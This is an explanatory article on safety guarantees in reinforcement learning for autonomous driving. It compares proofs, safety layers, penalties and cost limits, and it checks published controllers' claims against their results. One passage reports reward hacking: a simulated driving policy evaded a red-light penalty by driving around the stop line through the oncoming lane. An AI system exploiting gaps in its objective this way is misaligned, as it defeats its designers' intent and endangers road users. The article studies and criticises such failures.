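# Safety guarantees and heuristic safety in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

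## What a safety guarantee for a learned driving policy says

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Researchers apply it to autonomous driving because traffic produces far more situations than engineers can cover with hand-written rules. A car trained this way may drive well for a long time, but the training does not rule out a crash on the next trip. Researchers have therefore added checks, constraints and proofs to learned driving controllers, mostly between 2018 and 2023, but they use "safe" for results of very different strength. Some researchers prove that the car will never cause a collision. Others prove a claim about only the next two seconds or the next time step, and many report only that the car seldom crashed in a simulator.

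The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′|s, a) of each next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes distant rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

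J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In deployment the car drives with the policy that training produced.

A system from the University of Tartu illustrates these terms. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies in a simulator that advances in steps of 0.1 s. At each step the policy receives the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects and the positions of 200 road elements, all within 100 m, as well as the car's own speed and its next waypoints. It selects one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s² and one of thirteen steering angles. The policy earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light and harsh acceleration. The other moving cars run on the same policy, which is called self-play. One of the two networks accumulated 57 years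 of driving this way.

### Why training alone gives no assurance

An agent learns that an action is bad by taking it. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents in self-play start with random behaviour and crash frequently. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff (2023) trained an agent on recorded motorway traffic without any safety check. With their most detailed vehicle model, the agent crashed or left the road almost every time during the first third of training. These crashes are harmless in a simulator, but the weaknesses of learning by trial and error carry over into deployment.

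The return is an average. In the Tartu system, a collision at 10 m/s deducts 2 points when the penalty has its full weight, which equals the reward for eight waypoints. A manoeuvre with a 5% chance of such a collision therefore loses 0.1 points on average, plus any later reward the car misses because the collision ends its drive. If the manoeuvre gains an extra waypoint, a policy that maximises the return may choose it.

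The reward may also fail to describe what its designers want. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to go around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected by hand. Across three sets of test routes, the same policy was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, several of them caused by other road users. Sisask and colleagues consider the collision rates still too high for real roads, and they trained the policy with perfect sensing, which no real car has.

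Better training can make a driving policy much safer in simulation. Gigaflow, the 2025 self-play system that the Tartu group set out to reproduce, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. For human drivers in the United States, Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, and one crash per 24,800 km in the harder traffic of San Francisco. But Gigaflow's figure measures only empirical safety. It counts incidents among simulated cars and does not guarantee safety in situations the simulator never produced. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods. Its entry for model-free RL, which learns without a model of how the vehicle moves, is "none intrinsic".

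### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that a named property holds over a named period if named assumptions are true. To compare two guarantees, a reader also needs to know the traffic scenario and whether each guarantee covers training or only deployment. Wang and Althoff's controller, for example, guarantees that the car will never cause a collision or leave the road. This assumes that other road users stay within physical limits and traffic rules, that the car knows its position to 0.1 m and its speed to 0.1 m/s, and that the simplified vehicle model in the proof covers everything the real vehicle can do. The tests used German motorway recordings, and the safety check runs in both training and deployment. In driving, a similar-looking controller that Kochdumper and colleagues published in 2023 prevents collisions only within its planning horizon, and it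 runs only in deployment because its computations are less efficient.

Guarantees also differ in how strictly they rule out violations. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. Soft constraints enter the training objective and leave the agent free to take any action. A limit on expected cost is a soft constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with a requirement that must hold at every time step, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles.

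Hard guarantees depend heavily on conformance, which means that the model in the proof covers every behaviour of the real vehicle and its surroundings. The model can be far simpler than reality, as long as the motions it allows include all the real ones. Krasowski and colleagues add that the car must observe its state correctly within known noise bounds, so an unverified perception system undermines a proof about control.

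The software in a car can differ greatly from the system that a safety theorem describes. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave an existing policy unchanged in the states from which it stays safe forever, and correct it in the states from which the car can still get back to them. They prove that, if both sets of states are known exactly, the corrected policy avoids collisions after any disturbance that leaves the car inside them. Their implementation estimates the sets with neural networks. On 1,708 scenarios from the nuPlan driving logs, it repaired 117 of the 244 in which the original policy had collided or left the drivable area. Some of the other 127 may have been impossible to repair. But 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that the original policy had driven safely became unsafe, which should not happen with exact sets and an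 exact model.

Safety proofs for road traffic usually establish legal safety, meaning that the car never causes a collision, assuming other road users obey traffic law. A car that meets this guarantee can still be in a collision, because no controller can stop another driver from ramming a stationary car. Wang and Althoff fed random actions through their safety layer, a component outside the policy that checks its actions and changes unsafe ones. The car caused no collisions, but 11.5% of the scenarios ended in a collision caused by another vehicle. The other vehicles came from recordings, so some of these collisions probably happened because they could not react to a car behaving differently from the recorded one.

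### Verified actions and the induction argument

Most hard guarantees share one logical core, which Krasowski and colleagues set out in general form. Let Sₛ be the set of safe states, in which the specification holds. For collision avoidance these are the states in which the car touches nothing. A safety function φ(s, a) takes the value 1 if a check can verify action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check usually computes an enclosure of all the states that the car could reach by taking a in s. It then confirms that each of them lies in Sₛ and that each again offers at least one verified action. The verified actions in s form the set

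A_φ(s) = { a : φ(s, a) = 1 }

and S_φ is the set of states in which A_φ(s) is not empty. The function may reject actions that are in fact safe. It must never accept an unsafe one.

The central proposition is that if the car starts in a state in S_φ, some sequence of verified actions will keep it in Sₛ until the end of the episode. The proof is by induction. The first state has a verified action by assumption. By the definition of φ, every state that can follow a verified action is safe and has a verified action of its own, so the car can repeat the step until the episode ends. In an episode of finite length, the last state only has to be safe. The proof doesn't depend on the neural network, so it holds even if nobody understands the policy or its training has barely begun.

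The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a state that has a verified action, and in traffic it may not. Wang and Althoff removed 464 of their 2,816 motorway scenarios because their method found no safe longitudinal plan from the initial state.

The definition of φ is also recursive, since an action counts as verified only if the next state has a verified action, so it needs a base case. This is often a control invariant set, a set of safe states in which every state has an action that keeps the car inside the set. A check can confirm that the next state lies in this set, or it can examine a whole plan and require the plan to end there. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives a simple example of such a plan. The filter stores a sequence of control inputs, for many robots just a braking sequence, whose final state lies in a control invariant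 set. When the filter has to fall back on the stored sequence, it executes the first input and appends another that keeps the final state in the set, so the sequence never runs out.

### A car 50 metres from an obstacle

Much depends on the anchor, as in the case of a car that is travelling at 30 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and is 50 m from a stopped obstacle.

Suppose a car is moving at 30 m/s toward an obstacle 50 m ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². A safety layer that checks only for a collision within the next 0.1 s finds none, because the car covers at most about 3 m in that time. A layer that checks a 2 s braking plan also finds none, because the car covers 30 × 2 − ½ × 8 × 2² = 44 m and ends the plan 6 m short of the obstacle, still moving at 14 m/s. But the car needs 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 m to stop, so the crash was already unavoidable when both checks passed. The car hits the obstacle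 at √(30² − 2 × 8 × 50) = 10 m/s, 2.5 s after it began to brake.

Repeating the 2 s check does not help. If the car brakes fully from the start, the check first fails after half a second. By then the gap is 36 m, but the car needs 42.25 m to stop. A 0.1 s check does worse. If the policy holds its speed, the check keeps passing until the gap is about 3 m, and the car then crashes at roughly 29 m/s even with full braking.

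Rather than test for a collision, the layer can use the same 0.1 s step to test whether the next state lies in the set of states whose gap is at least the stopping distance v² / 2b, where v is the speed and b the maximum braking. A car in this set can always stay in it by braking fully, because over a time Δt the gap and the stopping distance both shrink by vΔt − ½b(Δt)². For a car holding 30 m/s, the check fails once the gap falls below 59.25 m, which leaves just enough room to stop.

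A safety guarantee can last longer than the time a controller looks ahead. A check that only rules out a collision in the next step protects the car for that step. The protection lasts for all time if the check instead keeps the car in a set where it can always remain. Similarly, a 2 s plan can carry an unlimited guarantee if it must end in such a set. Wang and Althoff impose this condition on their 2 s plans, using invariably safe sets (states from which a collision remains avoidable for unlimited time), because checking only the horizon can leave the car too fast and too close to a static obstacle.

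The safe set is easy to write down only while the obstacle stands still. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the simplest case as a static environment, where the robot can stop anywhere free of obstacles and stay there, and adds that a set computed for one environment may not be valid in another. A road is often a poor place to stop, because a car that brakes in the middle of a junction may be in the path of crossing traffic. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) considers a robot that knows only the surroundings it currently perceives. It limits safety to a finite horizon because safety over an unlimited horizon generally requires strong assumptions about the future environment. That is reasonable if the designers state the horizon, but it leaves open what happens when the car next perceives the road.

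### Masking, replacement and projection

A safety layer that can identify verified actions also needs a way to handle unverified ones. Krasowski and colleagues classify the options by how they change the action, and we can compare them using the same car. If the car approaches the obstacle at 30 m/s with a gap of 58 m, it must brake at about 3.3 m/s² or harder to stay in the set over the next 0.1 s.

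Action masking removes unverified actions before the policy chooses. For example, a policy might hold its speed, brake at 4 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s², with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If only the two braking actions are verified, the mask removes the first action and rescales the other probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The layer can check every action in a short list, but for continuous steering and acceleration it would need a description of the whole verified set. Krasowski and colleagues found no earlier work that used masking for continuous actions, and their own proposal works only when the verified set is a box centred in the full action range.

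Action replacement lets the policy select any action, then replaces an unverified one with a safe one, either a random verified action or one from a fail-safe controller. For example, if the policy selects holding its speed and that action is unverified, a fail-safe controller might brake at the full 8 m/s² instead. The layer needs only one safe action, so replacement is useful when computing the whole verified set takes too long.

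Action projection replaces the proposed action with the nearest verified one, here braking at about 3.3 m/s². Formally, it minimises the distance between the proposed and executed actions, subject to φ = 1. It changes the proposed action as little as possible at each step, but it tends to place the car on the edge of the safe set, which leaves fewer choices at the next step.

All three methods inherit the guarantee of the safety function, so the choice mainly affects how well the agent learns. Krasowski and colleagues compared them on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. None of the methods violated the safety constraint. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average, and adding a penalty each time the safety layer intervened improved learning further. The researchers advise against projection unless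 a suitable formulation already exists, because small numerical errors made the optimisation problem unsolvable. Both tests are stabilisation tasks without traffic, so the ranking may not hold for cars. More recently, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes projection a differentiable last layer of the policy, so that training takes the correction into account and the corrected action keeps the system in a control invariant set.

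### What published controllers claim

The most useful starting point for driving is Wang and Althoff's table of 29 works on safe RL for automated vehicles, which gives the type of guarantee they attribute to each.

| Type of guarantee | Works | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | Motorways, intersections, merging, urban roads, racing, car following |
| Unlimited time | 4 | Motorways (3), intersection (1) |
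| The considered horizon | 4 | Motorways (3), intersection (1) |
| One time step | 2 | Motorways |
| With a certain probability | 3 | Intersections |
| If the model is accurate | 1 | Car following |
| For linearised vehicle dynamics | 1 | Motorway, roundabout and intersection |

Fourteen of the works, nearly half, give no safety guarantee, although all were published as work on safety. Six of the 14 rely on shaping the reward or making the agent averse to risk, which Wang and Althoff believe can improve safety but never guarantee it. Most of the others check actions, but against a forecast that may be wrong or a fixed gap that has not been proven safe. A merging controller by Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021) is a borderline case because it lacks a guarantee only for manoeuvres that depend on reward shaping.

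Of the four entries with a guarantee that covers the planning horizon, two consider only static obstacles, and another uses a single central policy to steer every vehicle in the scene, so it doesn't have to predict other drivers. All four guarantees for unlimited time belong to policies that choose from a short list of discrete actions. In 2023 Wang and Althoff knew of no earlier planner with continuous actions and a hard guarantee for unlimited time, so they built one.

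For a wider survey, Krasowski and colleagues searched for work on safe RL in any application and found 620 papers. They kept 160 after reading titles and abstracts, and accepted 47 as provably safe in both training and operation. Of those 47, 18 concern autonomous driving. The researchers excluded methods that only verify a policy after training, but included some whose proofs would hold only if disturbances had a bound that the original papers do not assume.

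The two groups share authors but disagree about at least one controller. Krasowski and colleagues count a 2020 lane-changing system by Chen and colleagues among the 47. The system predicts human lane changes with a model of regret, and Wang and Althoff say it has no safety guarantee because that prediction might be inaccurate. Wang and Althoff's stricter standard is better for road traffic, because a proof that assumes a single forecast of another driver no longer holds once that driver does something else.

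## Crash penalties and limits on expected cost

The two most common ways to train for safety both assign a number to unsafe events. Engineers either subtract this number from the reward or keep it separate and limit its average. In their basic form, both methods act only during training, so nothing checks the finished policy's actions as it drives.

### Subtracting a penalty

Let c(s, a) be a cost that equals 1 in a step where the car collides and 0 otherwise. Training with a penalty maximises

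J_w(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − w c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where the weight w sets how many points of reward a collision costs. Designers can also give near misses a cost, for example whenever the gap to another vehicle falls below a chosen distance, so that the agent receives a warning before it crashes.

The weight w determines how much reward a manoeuvre must gain to offset its risk of a collision, as in the Tartu system. With any finite weight, a small enough risk is still worth taking for a given gain. If a risky manoeuvre gains 1 point, and later rewards are ignored, it is worth taking when the chance of a collision is below 1% with w = 100, or below 0.1% with w = 1,000.

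If the crash penalty outweighs all the reward a car can earn by driving, the best policy is to stand still. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained eleven published reward designs in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One design gave −1 for a collision and nothing for anything else. On the test routes, cars trained with it averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination. Another design combined a collision penalty with rewards for speed, lane position and smooth steering. Its cars averaged 24 km/h and reached half of their destinations, but they had 0.5 collisions per route, at an average speed of 16 km/h.

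### A reward from descriptions of danger

Huang and colleagues built a reward that depends on how dangerous the scene looks, so that the agent doesn't have to learn only by crashing. During training, CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, compares a bird's-eye view of the road with two fixed sentences. One describes a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. The reward rises the better the view matches the first sentence and falls the better it matches the second.

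A second part deals with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and animals. When an object detector finds one of them in the front camera image, a larger vision-language model describes the danger in the last few frames, and CLIP also compares the image with that description. The combined score, scaled between 0 and 1, sets the car's target speed, from standstill to full speed. The car earns reward for matching this speed while staying centred, steady and aligned with the road, and it receives a large penalty for crashing. After training, the engineers discard every model except the policy network.

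Huang and colleagues also present a theorem under the name "policy improvement guarantee". It states that

J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) − εₖ

where πₖ is the policy after k updates, J is the expected discounted sum of their reward, and εₖ is an approximation error that shrinks as training progresses. Under the usual assumptions about exploration and stable learning, an update can therefore lower the expected reward by at most εₖ.

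This inequality does not limit collisions. Suppose the old policy earns 0.5 points per step over 100 steps and never crashes, for a total of 50. The new policy earns 0.7 points per step but crashes at the end of one drive in five, with a penalty of 10 points. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is 70 − 2 = 68. The update satisfies the theorem, although the crash rate rises from 0 to 20%. The theorem would hold even without a crash penalty, a setting that Huang and colleagues tried in a separate experiment.

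The evidence for the method's safety is therefore empirical. Across ten test routes and three training runs, the policies reached 57% of their destinations, the highest share of any method compared. They had 0.20 collisions per drive, at an average impact speed of 1.75 km/h. An earlier method by the same group, which used only the two fixed sentences, reached 40% of destinations and had 0.10 collisions per drive, at an average of 10 km/h. The new reward reduced the impact speed but not the number of collisions, though the counts are small. If each policy drove each route once, the new method had six collisions and the earlier one had three.

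In four towns absent from training, the new method's average success rate fell to 5.8%, below the 14.3% of a hand-designed reward, though its impact speeds were still the lowest. The best support for using descriptions of danger comes from the policies trained without a crash penalty. They still reached half of their destinations, again with 0.20 collisions per drive, so the descriptions did teach them something about avoiding crashes.

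### Limiting the average cost

A designer who sets a penalty chooses the price of a crash without knowing what crash rate will result. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer chooses a limit d on the cost instead. Training then searches for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, with J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where J_R is the expected return without any penalty. A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which combines the two goals into one:

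L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d )

The algorithm alternates between changing the policy to increase L while λ stays fixed and updating the multiplier with λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a small step size. The multiplier grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. For a fixed λ, the policy step is the same as training with a penalty of weight λ, so the method in effect adjusts the crash penalty until the average cost meets the limit. Early in training, the policy can break the limit many times before λ is large enough.

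A policy can meet the limit on expected cost and still crash. Suppose each collision has a cost of 50 and the limit is an average of 5 per drive. A policy that crashes in 100 of 1,000 drives has an average cost of 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5, which meets the limit. It would still meet the limit if all 100 crashes happened in one difficult situation, such as a left turn across dense traffic, and the car crashed there every time.

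Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.95, a crash at step 20 adds only 50 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 17.9 to the cost, so up to 28% of drives could end in such a crash. A crash at step 45 or later adds less than 5, so a policy could crash that late in every drive and still meet the limit.

In theory, setting the limit on expected cost to zero would rule out crashes, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it has no chance of occurring. In practice, the algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of simulated drives, and even if none of them ends in a crash, the true average could still be above zero.

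Risk-aware RL replaces the average with a measure of the bad outcomes, such as the mean cost of the worst 5% of drives. In the example, the worst 50 of the 1,000 drives are all crashes, so their mean cost is 50 and a limit of 5 rules the policy out. This limit is twenty times stricter than the limit on the average, but a policy that crashes in 5 of 1,000 drives still passes, because its worst 50 drives have a mean cost of 5 × 50 / 50 = 5. Wang and Althoff list two risk-aware controllers, both for intersections, and do not attribute a guarantee to either.

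### Parallel constrained policy optimization

One of the older driving controllers with an expected-cost limit shows how easily readers can mistake such a limit for a guarantee. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended a method that Achiam and colleagues had introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Instead of adjusting a multiplier slowly over the whole of training, this method solves a small constrained problem at every update. If θ stands for the weights of the policy network and θₖ for their current values, the problem is

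maximise gᵀ(θ − θₖ)

subject to J_C(θₖ) − d + bᵀ(θ − θₖ) ≤ 0 and ½(θ − θₖ)ᵀH(θ − θₖ) ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward and b is the gradient of the expected cost. The first constraint keeps the predicted cost after the update within the limit. In the second, the matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, and δ keeps that alteration small because the linear predictions are accurate only near θₖ. If no step satisfies both constraints, the algorithm ignores the reward for that update and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the cost.

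Wen and colleagues added a neural network that estimates the expected cost and had several cars explore in parallel. The policy learns only from cars whose data give a solvable problem, and the cost-reducing step is needed only if there are no such cars. All the quantities in the problem are estimates, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can lead to a bad update and an unsafe action.

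They tested the method on two tasks in simulation. In the first, cars steered around a closed loop with a 3 m lane at a constant 50 km/h, with no other traffic. Leaving the lane incurred a cost of 100, and the cost limit was 1. In five training runs, none of the four cars training in parallel left the lane. Cars trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm without a cost limit, left it several times while learning.

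In the second task, a central policy set the accelerations of three cars following fixed paths through an intersection without traffic lights. Each collision had a cost of 50, and the limit on expected cost was 5. The average cost fell during training and then stayed close to the limit. Since a collision adds at most 50, an average near 5 means at least about one collision in every ten crossings. PPO's average cost was much higher, at about 30. Wen and colleagues treat a cost near the limit as a success, writing "the closer to the limit, the better", because faster crossings bring more risk. This makes sense for the optimisation problem they set, but it shows that a policy can meet the limit and still cause collisions regularly.

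In their survey table, Wang and Althoff list a parallel constrained controller for intersections, with one central policy for all vehicles. The description matches Wen and colleagues' system. They list the controller as having a guarantee for the considered horizon, but they write in the text that constrained RL treats safety as a soft constraint and lacks robust guarantees when obstacles move.

The original paper supports the text. Wen and colleagues divide safe RL into strictly safe and approximately safe methods, and class their own as approximately safe. Their constraint limits a discounted average over unlimited time, so there is no planning horizon for a guarantee to cover, and the method does not check individual actions. The central policy can still steer two of its own cars into each other. The confusion may come partly from the paper's conclusion, where Wen and colleagues write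 that the algorithm "can guarantee safety constraints during the learning process". With the entry corrected, 15 of the 29 works in the table have no guarantee, and three instead of four have one for the planning horizon.

### Predicting the next violation

More recent work keeps the limit on expected cost but gives the policy more information about danger. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the next collision or departure from the road. After each of the agent's drives, the program labels every state with that number, up to a maximum of 60, and the network trains on these labels. The network outputs a probability for each two-step range, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations.

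Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the predictions to five constrained RL algorithms. They trained on 5,000 scenarios from nuPlan and 5,000 from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and tested on another 1,000 from each. In the simulator, the surrounding vehicles reacted to the car. A collision or a departure from the road added 2 points to the cost. The table shows the average cost per scenario and the share of scenarios in which the car reached its destination, first without the predictions and then with them.

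| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| Trust region method with a controlled multiplier | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
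| Penalized PPO | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

The predictions lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons, but only penalized PPO improved in both cost and success on both datasets. The costs of two algorithms more than doubled on nuPlan. All the costs were far above those of the recorded human drivers, whose replayed trajectories averaged 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan.

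The predictions helped more clearly when the researchers added noise to the simulated distance sensor. The cost of constrained policy optimization rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, while the cost of the version with predictions stayed below 3.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and predictions for safety-critical deployments because it reduced costs most consistently. That recommendation is too strong given these results. The policy left the road in 14% of the Waymo test scenarios and 21% of the nuPlan ones. The version without predictions left the road in only 9% of the nuPlan scenarios, so adding predictions lowered the average cost but more than doubled the rate of road departures. The policy's costs on Waymo also varied widely, averaging 1.54 with a standard deviation of 7.13, so a small share of scenarios accounted for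 much of the total.

### The case for learning safety in training

An advantage of penalties and cost limits over methods with proofs is that the agent learns from the outcomes of its actions, so engineers do not have to model how other road users move or set bounds on what they might do. Such bounds are hard to choose in traffic like that in the Waymo training scenarios, which contain on average 85 vehicles and 12 pedestrians each. The proof fails if the bounds are too narrow, but widening them too much leaves the car hardly able to move.

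Training can also use information that is difficult to express as a set of safe states. Huang and colleagues give the example of one pedestrian standing on the pavement and another stepping into the road. Both pedestrians may be at a similar distance from the car, but a driver should respond to them very differently. A policy trained on camera images and descriptions of danger can learn this difference.

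The computation during driving is also light. Huang and colleagues put the response time of vision-language models at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. They avoid the delay by using the large models only in training. A policy that seldom attempts dangerous actions is useful even behind a safety layer, because the layer then has less to correct.

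### Editing a policy only where it fails

Training for safety can damage what a policy already does well. Guan and Li measured this when they tested recoverability policy editing, their method of correcting an existing policy only where needed. For comparison, they used ordinary RL to retrain all the weights of the same policy to produce safer actions, using the same unsafe scenarios.

The retrained policy repaired 111 of the 244 unsafe test scenarios, nearly as many as the 117 that editing repaired. But it failed in 593 of the 1,464 safe ones, compared with 13 for the edited policy. Retraining therefore raised the number of unsafe scenarios from 244 to 726, while editing lowered it to 140.

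The edited policy does not learn from a collision penalty. In the theory, each state s outside the original policy's safe set has the value

G(s) = β^τ if the car returns to the safe set after τ steps without an accident, and 0 otherwise

with β between 0 and 1, so training favours the quickest safe return. In the tested version, one network estimates F, which indicates whether the original policy will stay safe, and another estimates G. The correction switches on when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and it switches off when F rises above 0.9. In the scenarios that were safe to begin with, it was active for only 1.2% of the time.

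The tested version also falls short of the proof because its network estimates safety over the length of a drive instead of for all time. It learns F from simulated drives of limited length, labelling a state as safe if no accident follows before the drive ends.

### A distance rule in the reward and in the mask

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents MoE-RM-SRL, a highway controller that uses a safe-distance rule twice. The rule tests whether a following car could avoid a collision if the car ahead braked as hard as possible. The controller first uses it to shape the reward. In lane keeping, the car earns points for speed only while its distance to the car ahead is safe. During a lane change, its distances to four surrounding vehicles must all be safe.

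The rule also restricts which actions the car can take. At every step the controller checks the distances to the vehicles in front and behind, in the car's own lane and in the adjacent one. A table with 16 rows, one for each combination of results, lists which of the four actions (speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lane) are allowed. The controller has eleven networks, called experts, each trained for a different set of actions. The first can select any of the four. If its selection isn't allowed, the controller switches to an expert that lacks that action, and repeats this until an expert selects an allowed one. The controller does this in both training and deployment, so the rule acts as a mask on the actions.

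But the mask does not guarantee safety. When the distances in front and behind are both too short and a lane change is ruled out, the table allows only holding speed. Braking might cause a rear-end collision, but holding speed behind a vehicle that is already too close is not safe either. Yan and colleagues wrote the table so that it always allows an action, but they do not prove that this action avoids a crash.

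In ordinary simulated traffic, the controller had no collisions on two-lane and multi-lane roads or at motorway entrances and exits. An RL baseline with a Lagrange multiplier, trained by the same researchers, was collision-free in 96.9% of two-lane drives, 57.1% of entries and 40.0% of exits. However, the speeds were low for a highway. The car's top speed was 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 m/s. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every vehicle.

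When other cars forced their way into its lane, the controller collided in 13.4% of multi-lane drives and 7.1% of two-lane drives. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the algorithm stays collision-free in both training and deployment.

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time in the two-lane test with forced lane changes. Without the safe-distance reward, the share of collision-free drives fell from 92.9% to 87.1%. Without the layer of experts that applies the mask, it fell to 38.8%, so restricting the actions improved safety far more than shaping the reward in this system. The quality of the rule mattered just as much, since the share fell to 37.7% without a module that, among other things, makes the rule treat a car straddling the lane marking as being in both lanes.

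## Blocking actions by hand-written rules or a single forecast

Yan and colleagues' mask prevented many collisions but had no safety proof, and several other controllers block actions in a similar way. The induction argument requires a safety layer to reject every unsafe action and to ensure that the car still has a safe action at the next step. A hand-written rule fails the first condition when it leaves out something that other drivers may do. A forecast with a single future for each road user also fails it, because the layer checks actions against only that future. The second condition fails when the layer falls back on a standard action, such as braking, without checking that it is safe in the current situation.

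### A minimum gap and a learned look-ahead

Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, combined a hand-written rule with a neural forecast on a simulated three-lane highway. Their network receives 20 numbers that describe the car and up to six vehicles around it, and selects one of eight driving actions. Before the car executes the action, a rule tests whether

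d − T_min v > d_min

where d is the distance to another vehicle, v is the speed at which the two are closing, T_min is a minimum time to collision and d_min is a minimum gap. If the test fails, the layer replaces the action. It brakes hard when a collision is close in time, brakes normally when there is more time, and holds the speed when there is more still.

The rule depends on the closing speed but not on how fast the vehicles are travelling. Suppose the car is 10 m behind another vehicle, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and d_min is 5 m. The closing speed is zero, so the rule lets the car hold its speed. If the vehicle ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56.25 m. If worn tyres limit the car to 6 m/s², it needs 75 m. Even if both brake at the same instant, the car needs a gap of 18.75 m, so it hits the vehicle ahead.

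Baheri and colleagues expected the rule to miss some dangers, so they added a recurrent neural network, trained on drives by an earlier version of the policy, to predict the next few states. If a predicted state violates the gap rule, the agent receives a large negative reward, and the program stores the experience in a memory of dangerous cases. Each training update draws equally from this memory and a memory of safe cases. The look-ahead therefore acts as an early crash penalty and never blocks an action.

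Baheri and colleagues trained the policies for 3,500 episodes in traffic of varying density, where other vehicles had random top speeds and sometimes changed lanes at random. They tested the policies 3,000 times. The policy with the look-ahead had significantly fewer collisions than the one with only the gap rule, but collisions still occurred and became more frequent in denser traffic. The paper presents the counts only in a bar chart. The researchers do not claim a guarantee, and they write that in self-driving cars "even a single collision is not acceptable".

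### Predicting lane changes from one driver's choices

Many highway collisions happen because another driver changes lanes unexpectedly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent them with a model based on regret theory, which comes from behavioural economics and assumes that people anticipate how much they will regret a choice. The model describes a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle while faster traffic approaches in the next lane. The driver changes lanes if

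w(p) q(g) + (1 − w(p)) q(−1) > 0

Here p is the driver's estimate of the chance of a safe lane change, calculated as the time to collision with the approaching vehicle divided by 3.5 s and capped at 1. The benefit of the faster lane is g, on a scale where a collision counts as −1. The function w describes how people distort probabilities, and q represents regret by giving large differences extra weight.

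Chen and colleagues fitted the model to one volunteer's choices in a driving simulator. It matched 83% of the choices it was fitted to. The safety supervisor uses the model to predict where other vehicles will be over the next 0.7 s. If the car would come too close to another vehicle, the supervisor replaces a lane change with staying in the lane, and speeding up with slowing down.

The test used a 400 m stretch of two-lane road in the CARLA simulator. One vehicle travelled at 5.56 m/s and blocked another whose target speed was 12.5 m/s, while the learning car approached in the next lane. Every run started from the same positions. The learning car collided in 129 of 1,500 training runs (8.6%) without the supervisor, and there were no collisions when the supervisor was active. Elsewhere the paper reports a 14.5% collision rate for unsupervised training, with 3.46% of trials still ending in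 a collision after the policy had settled.

The simulated drivers decided when to change lanes using the same regret model as the supervisor. The supervisor therefore had the right model of every driver, which it would not have on a real road. Chen and colleagues assumed all drivers are alike and left different types of driver for later work, yet they write that "safety is guaranteed during training".

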